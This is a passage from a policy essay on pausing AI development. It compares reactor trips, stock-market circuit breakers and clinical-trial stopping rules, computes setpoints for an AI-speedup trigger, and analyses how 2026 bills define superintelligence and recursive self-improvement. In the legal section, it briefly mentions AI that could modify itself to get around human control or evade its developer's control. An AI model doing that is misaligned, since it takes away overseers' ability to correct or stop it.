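The protection system also trips the reactor if the system itself loses power. A pause rule could treat missing data the same way, so a company that failed to report on time would have to stop until it reported.

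Operators raise the setpoint for one of the trips in steps as the reactor's power increases. As power rises from 20%, an alarm sounds at 26%, and they have to press buttons to move the setpoint from 30% to 40%. They repeat this every ten percentage points until the setpoint reaches its maximum of 106.5%. A regulator could raise a speed limit for AI in similar steps, each requiring a deliberate decision.

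### Markets: what people do when a halt is near

A market-wide circuit breaker stops all share trading after a large fall in prices. The United States introduced its first one in 1988, after the Dow Jones index of leading shares lost 22.6% in a single day. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the broader S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the day.

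The exchanges took several attempts to arrive at these numbers. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), the first thresholds were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, which were 12% and 19% at the time. The exchanges raised them to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but share prices had risen so much that a fall of only 4.5% stopped trading that October.

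The fixed number of points had gone out of date, much as a fixed compute threshold does, so they switched to percentages and set them at 10%, 20% and 30%. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the Dow dropped about 9% within minutes without triggering a halt, so they lowered the thresholds to today's levels.

The 7% halt was triggered four times between March 9 and 18, 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. On March 16 it was triggered one second after the market opened. The MWCB Working Group found that volatility subsided after trading resumed, and concluded that the halts had worked as intended. But the group consisted of exchanges and trading firms judging their own system, and volatility might have subsided anyway. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped working before the halts and thinks it would probably have been fine without them (Vereckey,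 in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*).

China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From January 4, 2016, a 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. Both halts were triggered on the first day and again on January 7, when the fall reached 7% one minute after trading resumed, as DW reported. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Analysts cited in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) said the thresholds had been too low and too close together.

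The regulator itself blamed a "magnet effect", according to Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*. Traders sell while they still can because they fear a halt will trap them, and their selling pushes prices toward the level that triggers it. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) model how this can happen in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. They also found that volatility and trading in the US market rose as prices approached a threshold.

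Other evidence is mixed. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) lists 33 studies, of which 21 found a magnet effect and 12 did not. Most of the studies examined limits on single shares or futures, not halts of a whole market. It is also hard to distinguish a rush to trade before a halt from the panic that pushed prices close to the trigger.

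WFE, the exchanges' international trade group, found that traders held back just before the March 2020 halts. The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect either. It noted that the S&P 500 fell 6.1% on March 11 without reaching 7%, and 12.2% on March 16 without reaching 13%. This evidence covers only a handful of days, but it suggests that traders don't inevitably rush to sell when the thresholds are far apart.

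Whether AI companies would rush probably depends on whom the trigger stops. If it would stop only one company, that company has a reason to slow down or make its progress look slower. If it would stop everyone, each company gains by finishing a training run first, because it keeps its lead throughout the pause. Rushing would also raise the measured pace of progress and bring the halt closer.

Chen recommends setting thresholds well outside normal volatility, because a threshold that ordinary news can reach will make the market less stable. An AI trigger has the same problem if ordinary variation in progress, or in its measurement, can set it off.

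### Trials: the cost of looking often

Medical researchers check the results of a long trial as they come in, because it would be wrong to keep giving patients a drug that is clearly harmful or to withhold one that clearly works. But each check is another chance to mistake random variation for an effect. If a drug does nothing and researchers test for a difference at the usual 5% level, a single check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With five evenly spaced checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%.

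A stopping boundary keeps the total chance of a false positive at 5% by requiring stronger evidence at each look than a single test would. In the method that the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed in 1977, researchers who look five times stop only for a result that chance would produce less than 1.6% of the time. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a method in 1979 that is very strict early on. With five looks, researchers stop at the first only for a result that chance would produce about once in 200,000 trials, but at the last they can accept one that chance would produce about 4% of the time.

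A trial's stopping boundaries can be stricter for benefit than for harm. The Women's Health Initiative, a US study of 16,608 women taking either combined hormone therapy or a placebo, accepted a 5% risk of wrongly stopping for harm but only 2.5% for benefit. In 2002, after an average of 5.2 years of follow-up out of a planned 8.5, breast cancer cases crossed the boundary for harm and the trial stopped.

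An independent board usually reviews a trial's interim results, which the company and the treating doctors normally don't see, and recommends whether to continue. The board treats the stopping boundary as a guide and also considers other evidence. An AI evaluator could have the same role, under a plan that sets the measurement dates and the total risk of a false alarm before the first result arrives.

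The very strict early boundary would be a poor model for AI. It suits a trial in which early results come from few patients and waiting does little harm. If AI progress is accelerating, waiting for that much evidence could be the most harmful choice.

### A setpoint for AI

An AI setpoint needs a dangerous value, an allowance for error and an allowance for delay. Because speeds of progress are multiples of a baseline, the calculation divides by the allowances instead of subtracting them:

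setpoint = dangerous speed / (measurement error × growth during the delay)

For example, suppose the danger level is Forethought's 3x. METR's estimate for Anthropic was 1.9x, with an interval reaching 2.8x, so suppose also that a measurement can be 1.47 times too low. If halting takes three months and the speed doubles every six months, the speed grows by a factor of 1.41 before the halt. Dividing 3 by both factors gives a setpoint of about 1.4x. At that reading, the true speed could already be 2.1x and could reach 3x by the time work stopped.

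Better measurements and faster halts would allow a higher setpoint:

| Reading may be too low by a factor of | Halt after 2 weeks | Halt after 3 months | Halt after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.9x | 1.4x | 1.0x |
| 1.25 | 2.3x | 1.7x | 1.2x |
| 1 (no error) | 2.8x | 2.1x | 1.5x |

With today's measurement error and a six-month delay, the trigger would have to fire at the normal pace of progress.

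The figure of 1.4x is probably too high, for two reasons. First, it ignores the lag from averaging. If the speed doubles every six months, it is already about 1.85 times its average over the past year, which would lower the setpoint to 0.8x. Second, the figure mixes two scales. METR measured overall progress, and Forethought's 3x for software is only about 2x on that scale. Starting from 2x, the setpoint falls to just under 1x even without the lag. A company could not use a trigger that fired at less than the normal pace, so it would have to measure better or halt faster before it could rely on any setpoint.

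### False alarms and short holds

Measurement error alone could set off even a 1.4x trigger. If readings can be 1.47 times too high as well as too low, a company whose progress had not sped up at all could measure 1.47x. METR's own interval allows for a smaller overestimate, but the range from other analyses of its data allows for a larger one.

With symmetrical errors of this size, about one reading in 30 would reach the setpoint by chance. Six independent readings a year would give an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. A company with a true speedup of only 1.2x would reach the setpoint in almost one reading in five.

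A medical statistician might want to limit the risk of a false alarm to 5% per year. With six readings, that would require a setpoint of 1.6x. But a company that measured just under 1.6x could be progressing at 3.3x three months later, above the danger level. At current precision, no single setpoint triggers early enough while keeping the risk of false alarms low enough.

A two-stage trigger can ease this conflict by making the first response brief. A reading of 1.4x would automatically start a two-week hold, during which an evaluator would repeat the measurement with different data. A long pause would follow only if the second reading also reached 1.4x. For a company at its normal pace, the chance of a mistaken long pause would drop from about 3% per check to 0.1%, if the errors in the two readings were independent.

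Confirmation also makes it easier to miss a real acceleration. At a true speed of 2.1x, a single reading would fall below the setpoint 2.5% of the time, and at least one of two readings would fall below it about 5% of the time. Confirmation still seems worthwhile, because false alarms would fall much more than misses would rise. But two readings based on the same benchmarks would share many of their errors, so false alarms would fall less than if their errors were independent.

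The short hold greatly reduces the work time lost to false alarms. Six readings a year would cause about 0.2 false alarms on average. With a two-week hold, about 3 days of work would be lost a year, compared with 18 days if every alarm led to a three-month pause.

An automatic hold also shortens the delay. Forethought's danger level is a speed, so the hold only has to stop the pace from rising, for example by keeping the newest model out of AI research. If the hold took effect within two weeks, the setpoint in the table would rise from 1.4x to 1.9x, and error alone would produce a reading that high less than once in 2,000 checks. But most of the delay at Anthropic came before anyone had a reading to act on, so an automatic hold saves little time unless the evaluator is already monitoring the company.

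China's experience suggests that the trigger for the second stage should not be just a slightly higher number. Once the 5% halt ended, traders knew that a further fall of two percentage points would close the market, so they hurried to sell. An AI company released from a short hold could likewise hurry to finish its work before a long pause. The hold should therefore continue until the second measurement is ready, even if that takes longer than two weeks.

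### Where the comparison breaks down

A reactor's safety limits come from physics and experiments, such as heating fuel until it fails and measuring the temperature. The 3x danger level, by contrast, comes from a rough research note, and nobody can run an AI company past the point of danger to find a better figure. If the true danger level were 2x, the setpoint in the illustration would fall from 1.4x to just under 1x, so uncertainty about the danger level matters at least as much as METR's measurement error.

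Technicians can also calibrate a reactor instrument by applying a known pressure to its sensor and checking the reading. METR's method can't be tested this way because no AI company has a known speedup. An evaluator could check whether the method detects a known acceleration in artificial benchmark data, but this would test only the statistics, not whether the benchmarks reflect real research ability.

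All three fields also have more experience with their triggers than AI does. Medical researchers have run many thousands of trials, and reactor operators have dealt with many trips. US exchanges have halted the whole market on only five days since 1988, and experts still disagree about whether the four halts in 2020 helped. AI has had one declared threshold, and it did not require a halt.

The most important difference may be what happens after the stop. A closed stock market can reopen with much the same shares and traders, and patients who leave a trial can receive ordinary care. Stopping a reactor is less simple, because its fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction ends. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but three melted down after a tsunami disabled their cooling.

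Dangers would also remain after AI research stopped. Someone could steal or misuse the existing models, and a misaligned model that a company continued to run could still do harm. Rivals outside the agreement would keep working, and new chips could let progress jump when the pause ended. Just as a reactor needs cooling after a trip, an AI pause needs security for the models, continued monitoring and a rule for restarting.

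## Can a law define superintelligence or recursive self-improvement?

A regulator can order a nuclear reactor to shut down because the reactor's license states the limits as numbers. A law that stopped AI development at superintelligence or recursive self-improvement would need definitions that officials and courts could apply just as reliably.

A legal definition of superintelligence or recursive self-improvement should let a developer tell in advance whether the law covers its plans. The government must also be able to prove a violation with evidence it can realistically get. Finally, the definition must survive a challenge in court, since US courts can strike down a law so vague that people can't tell what it prohibits or that officials can enforce it however they like.

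Montana's highest court struck down a vague speed limit in 1998. The state had no numerical daytime limit for cars and only required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper" under the conditions. The court reversed the conviction of a man who had driven at 85 miles per hour, because drivers couldn't know from the law which speeds were illegal. The state adopted a limit of 75 the next year.

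US courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation, since a company can study the law or ask the regulator before it acts. They are stricter when a law carries criminal penalties. A definition may therefore be clear enough for a reporting requirement but too vague for a law that imposes prison sentences.

### Superintelligence in books and in bills

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines the term as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The Statement on Superintelligence, an October 2025 open letter, describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

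Both definitions are clear enough for a discussion about the future, but a developer could not apply either. The developer would have to know which domains count and how large a lead is "significant". "All humans" could mean each person separately or everyone working together, and a company of thousands can do things that no single person can. One failed task may show that a model has not reached this level, but proving that it has would take tests of nearly everything people do. The developer could run those tests only after building the model, and would already have broken a ban by doing so.

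The Statement's condition for lifting a ban is also vague. As quoted in a draft data center bill from the U.S. Senate (2026), the condition is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", along with strong public support. Someone would have to decide when scientists agreed. By contrast, the same draft defines an AI data center by its "buildings, equipment, structures, and other stationary items", which an inspector can see in person.

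The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, defines superintelligence by three conditions. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a superintelligence can work on its own for long periods, matches or exceeds human cognition, and may be able to modify itself in ways that get around human control. Requiring all three narrows the definition, but "may be able to" makes the third easy to allege and hard to disprove. The bill's main purpose, according to the text on Congress.wiki, is to test AI and give Congress evidence for later rules, so the imprecision does less harm here. Violators would still face penalties of at least $1 million a day.

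Lawmakers in the United States and the United Kingdom have since proposed outright bans, as Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The US bill, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, uses a much lower threshold than Bostrom. It covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that a developer could easily modify to do so. Suppose an AI equals a typical professional in six out of ten kinds of intellectual work and does worse in the other four. Bostrom would not call it superintelligent, but a prosecutor could argue that the Act covers it because six out of ten is a broad range.

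Their bill also defines AI as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", a capability nobody could safely test. A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". A court would probably look closely at a definition this loose in a law with such severe penalties.

### A ban on whatever might come before

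Representative Greg Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X a day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, and later called for a "skinny bill" on the subject. When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the bill with Sanders. But Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, notes that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it.

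The bill instead bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six examples. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions a system's ability to deceive humans, help design weapons of mass destruction, and modify its own functions. Another example is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. A company could not even possess a system with any of these characteristics.

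Reason argues that this would outlaw AI that companies already use, since the sponsors' press release describes today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". That depends on how much of the research an AI has to automate. If automating any part is enough, the leading companies would be breaking the law the day it took effect. If the AI has to automate the whole process, the ban might not apply until AI needed no human researchers. Courts often choose the narrower reading of an unclear criminal law, so the ban could start to apply years later than the sponsors intended.

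The phrase "could lead to" has a similar weakness. In 2015, the US Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had to guess how dangerous a typical version of each crime would be. The court saw much less of a problem with laws that apply a risk standard to what a person actually did. A ban on what an AI might lead to requires the same kind of guess. Lawmakers could avoid it by regulating what a company is doing with the AI instead.

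Other 2026 federal proposals don't define recursive self-improvement either. Representative Brad Sherman's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) lists "recursively self-improving AI" and hacking among the "indicator properties of ambition", so a developer would also have to work out what "ambition" means.

The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), a House bill by Representative George Whitesides, uses "self-improving" only in its name. Its text covers the ability to "autonomously facilitate or conduct research on or development of" AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could agree to evaluate a company's leading model only if the company promised to disclose, on request, how much it had used AI to develop that model. The company could either provide figures it already keeps or estimate how much AI did "without human review" and explain its method. Whitesides's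 office presents the bill as a response to the *Pacing the Frontier* statement by AI company employees.

This is the most practical of the federal texts because it relies on ordinary business records. But it is a condition of a voluntary agreement, so a company could avoid the disclosure by declining to sign.

Existing laws mostly avoid defining superintelligence or recursive self-improvement. California's SB 53, which New York's amended RAISE Act largely follows, covers the risk that a model causes mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, for instance by evading its developer's control. Under SB 53, a company would not create a "catastrophic risk" merely by having AI do all of its research. The EU's AI Act mentions models "training other models" in its introductory recitals, and the accompanying voluntary code of practice lists the ability to automate AI research as something developers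 should consider. Neither sets a point at which a developer has to stop.

### What is the "self"?

In the strictest sense, today's AI hardly improves itself. Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), a Chinese newspaper column whose title means "When AI starts building itself", traces the first clear definition of recursive self-improvement, an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms, to a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky. In practice, one model usually helps people train another. Even HyperAgents, a Meta research system that can change the part of itself responsible for making changes, mostly alters its programs and tools and doesn't retrain the underlying model.

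A law that forbids an AI to "improve itself" would have a large loophole. A company could have its current model design, train and test the next one, then truthfully say that the current model had not changed.

Lawmakers could define the "self" in self-improvement more broadly, as a family of models, but a company can give its next model a new name. They could define it as all the AI a company runs, but that would cover nearly every developer, because nearly all of them already use some AI to improve other AI. Even this broader definition would miss a loop between companies, in which one trains its models on the output of another's. In Burtsev's model, such a loop can sustain itself when neither company's research would do so alone.

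The writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio thinks better drafting alone would not solve the problem. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is and quotes a technical paper's view that any self-improvement loop assumes "some signal can substitute for human judgment". A test score can replace a person's judgment of whether code runs, for example, but no comparable signal exists for whether a research question is worth asking. AI agents are also copies of the same trained model, and Salvaggio compares a closed loop of them to a microphone placed next to its own loudspeaker, which produces a howl instead of a better sound.

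This is a good objection to the term, but a weaker reason to doubt the danger. METR's evidence that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled does not depend on there being a "self" that improves. The loop could speed up without turning into noise because people still supplied much of the judgment. But Salvaggio's question is useful for drafting, because it suggests replacing "self" with a list of the judgments that people used to make. A law could depend on whether a person or an AI chose the research question, designed the experiment, judged the result and decided to use it. Company records can show which of them made each decision.

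### When does using AI tools become recursive?

People have long used computers to design better computers, and programmers use the old version of a compiler (the software that translates code for the machine) to build the new one. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that AI developers have likewise spent years using one generation of models to write code for the next.

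Self-improvement is recursive only if the improved model helps to develop the next one. If a model helps to train a successor that only answers customers' questions, the loop ends there. A regulator could check fairly easily what the successor is used for, because a company's computing records show which model ran which job.

But the leading companies already give their researchers new models, so all of them would meet this test. "Recursive" is therefore the easiest of the three words to define but the least useful for deciding when to stop, and that decision depends mostly on how the law defines "autonomous".

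### How much human involvement is enough?

Suppose a researcher gives an AI agent a one-paragraph instruction, and the agent works for two weeks on improving a training method and submits a result. A manager reviews it for five minutes and approves it.

Scribner defines recursive self-improvement as AI building better versions of itself "without human guidance", but this agent had some guidance. The House monitoring bill refers to work "without human review", but someone reviewed the result. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* reports that international scientists have called for a red line at AI that improves itself without explicit human approval, but the manager approved. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a House discussion draft, defines AI using the phrase "without significant human oversight", which doesn't settle whether five minutes of oversight is significant.

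Two weeks of research by an AI would not count as autonomous under any of the first three phrases, but Anthropic's measure of AI-led work, which allows high-level supervision, would include it.

A law could set a minimum for what counts as review. The reviewer might need access to the underlying data, the power to reject the work, and enough time to understand it. The law could instead address how much of the work AI did without review, as the House bill does. Nobody would then have to find the exact point where assistance becomes autonomy, though a trigger would still need a threshold.

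### Five tiers instead of one line

The Chinese column avoids a single line by dividing AI research into five tiers, with stricter requirements at each:

| Tier | What AI does | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary research assistance | Nothing extra |
| 2 | Automatic optimization toward a fixed goal | Isolate the system and keep logs |
| 3 | Proposes its own hypotheses and changes its own structure | Restrict its resources and permissions; allow outside testing |
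| 4 | Most of the research process | Get a special license and submit to continuous audits |
| 5 | Full recursive self-improvement | In principle, no unsupervised development; highest security and joint international evaluation of every experiment |

Full recursive self-improvement has five steps in this scheme. The AI identifies its own weaknesses, proposes new methods, builds a new version, and judges independently whether that version is better and safe. The new version then repeats the process with less help from people. By this standard, the column's author rated every example public by July 2026 as "weak" self-improvement at most. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms, relied on scoring rules that people wrote in advance, so it would probably fall in tier 2. At Anthropic, people still chose the research questions and decided which findings went into the next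 model.

Tiers make mistakes less serious, because a company wrongly placed in tier 3 instead of tier 2 faces outside testing rather than a ban. But they also create four boundaries to dispute instead of one. Deciding whether AI does "most of the research process" raises all the same difficulties as counting AI's share of the work. A ban that applied only to full self-improvement could also come too late, since a company could stay out of tier 5 by leaving one of the five steps to a person.

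The column also proposes that different systems handle different steps, so that no single AI can propose, make and approve a change. Regulators could check this separation. But copies of the same model might share blind spots, so the rule would have to define how different the systems must be.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, is also trying to define where recursive self-improvement begins. In August 2026, it used an $875,000 grant to start a project on recursive self-improvement and self-modifying AI (*IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell recursive self-improvement from routine development and "which configurations call for stronger safeguards".

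Looking at how a model is set up and used seems more promising than looking for one definition. A model that writes code for a human-designed experiment could need fewer safeguards than the same model choosing experiments and judging the results. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* says there is still "no consensus" on what oversight should look like.

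### Numbers, standards and lists

In a 1992 article, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared how much work precise rules and broad standards require. A rule takes more work to write because someone has to settle the details in advance, while a standard takes more work to apply because someone has to settle them in every case. Rules therefore suit conduct that is common and similar from case to case, such as driving, and standards suit conduct that is rare and varied.

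By that reasoning, the law should use a standard for AI research, since only a few companies lead the field and each works differently. But courts give a standard its meaning by deciding cases over many years, and an intelligence explosion might be over before a court heard the first appeal. A regulator could speed this up with advance rulings, like those the US tax authority gives on planned transactions. A developer would describe how it intended to use its AI, and the regulator would say within a few weeks whether the law allowed that use.

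A list of banned activities is clearer than a general standard, but people can work around it. When the United States banned particular drugs by name, chemists sold slightly altered versions. Congress responded in 1986 with a law covering "substantially similar" substances, and lawyers have argued about that phrase ever since. Similarly, if a law banned AI from "modifying its own weights", a company might have the AI modify a copy instead.

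State Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, a California bill introduced on December 7, 2026, relies mainly on numbers. It would cap the share of computing power that goes to recursive self-improvement. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* describes the bill's limits as "speed limits". Large developers would also publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Independent verifiers would check these reports, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Office of Senator Josh Becker's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* presents the bill as a way to let safety keep up with innovation. California lawmakers also announced a package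 that day that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026)).

A cap on the computing power used to improve AI models is easier to verify than a judgment about a model's intelligence, but it needs a rule for which work counts. An AI agent that searches training code for errors could be reducing risk, improving the next model or both. If the cap were 20% of a company's computing power and such work took up 10%, the company could report 25% if it counted that work and 15% if it didn't.

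The bill applies to the five fastest-moving labs, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). A lab can't know whether it is among the five without its rivals' data, so the state would have to publish the list before the bill's duties took effect.

### Presumptions and agencies

A rebuttable presumption treats a fact that is easy to prove as evidence of one that is hard to prove, unless the company shows otherwise. The EU already presumes that some models are highly capable based on their training compute. Similarly, if a company's pace doubled, a law on self-improvement could presume that AI caused the increase unless the company's own data showed otherwise.

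This works for an order to hold back a model, but not for a prison sentence. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a criminal trial may not shift the burden of proof to the defendant on an element of the crime. The sponsors of a ban therefore have to choose between severe criminal penalties and shifting the burden of proof, which is the best technique for dealing with secret evidence.

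Lawmakers can also let an agency define the terms and update them. The House monitoring bill lets NIST's director decide which systems are "frontier", and California's emergency services office would adjust the computing caps every quarter. If the pace of progress doubled every six months, it would rise by 41% between adjustments, which is uncomfortable but far better than waiting for a legislature to update the caps.

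In 2024, US courts stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear federal laws, so Congress would have to explicitly give the agency the power to define the term. An agency can also weaken a definition under pressure from companies or politicians. Publishing its reasons and the data behind each change would at least make the weakening visible.

### Rewriting one clause

The precursor in the Sanders–Casar bill, "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, is a good candidate for redrafting because it describes the right danger in words that nobody can measure. One possible version combines a number, a presumption and an agency:

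> If AI systems selected more than half of a developer's experiments in the previous quarter, weighted by computing power, and the developer is on the agency's published list, it may not use a new model for AI research until the agency has reviewed the model. An experiment is any training run or test intended to make AI more capable. It counts as selected by a person only if a named employee recorded the reason for choosing it before it began. The restriction does not apply if the developer shows, by the agency's published method, that its progress is less than 1.5 times as fast as in 2024. The agency may change either threshold once a quarter, with 30 days' notice.

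The revised wording replaces "capacity" with actual use, so no court has to guess what a model might do. "Automate" now refers to selecting experiments, which is close to the judgment that AI is still worst at, and 1.5 replaces "greatly". The wording also drops "self", so it applies whether the AI belongs to the developer or to another company. The figures of one half and 1.5 are illustrations. The consequence is mild enough for a civil rule.

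A developer could tell from the records in its own logs whether the clause applied, and an auditor could check a sample of those records. If employees had copied the AI's reasons into 10% of the records, a random sample of 50 would include at least one such record 99.5% of the time, though the auditor would still have to recognize it. The agency would have to decide in advance how to measure progress, because reasonable methods can give very different results.

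The new clause gives the right answer in simple cases but still misses several that matter:

| Case | Does the clause apply? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher chooses an experiment and AI writes all the code | No | Nothing |
| AI selects 60% of experiments by computing power, and progress has doubled | Yes | Nothing |
| AI selects 900 small experiments that use 10% of the computing power; people select 100 large ones | No | The small experiments may produce most of the new ideas |
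| AI finds a better algorithm by mathematical reasoning, with no experiments | No | The clause counts only experiments |
| A company calls its experiments safety research | No, unless an auditor objects | "Intended" depends on the company's account of its purpose |
| A new model could run all the research, but AI selected few experiments last quarter | No | The restriction comes up to a quarter late |

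Lawmakers could fix most of these problems, but each fix would add another term to define. Counting experiments instead of computing power would include the 900 small ones, but a company could then have people select thousands of trivial experiments to keep AI's share below half. Restoring the word "capacity" would cover the new model before anyone used it, but the agency would again need a test of what an AI could do.
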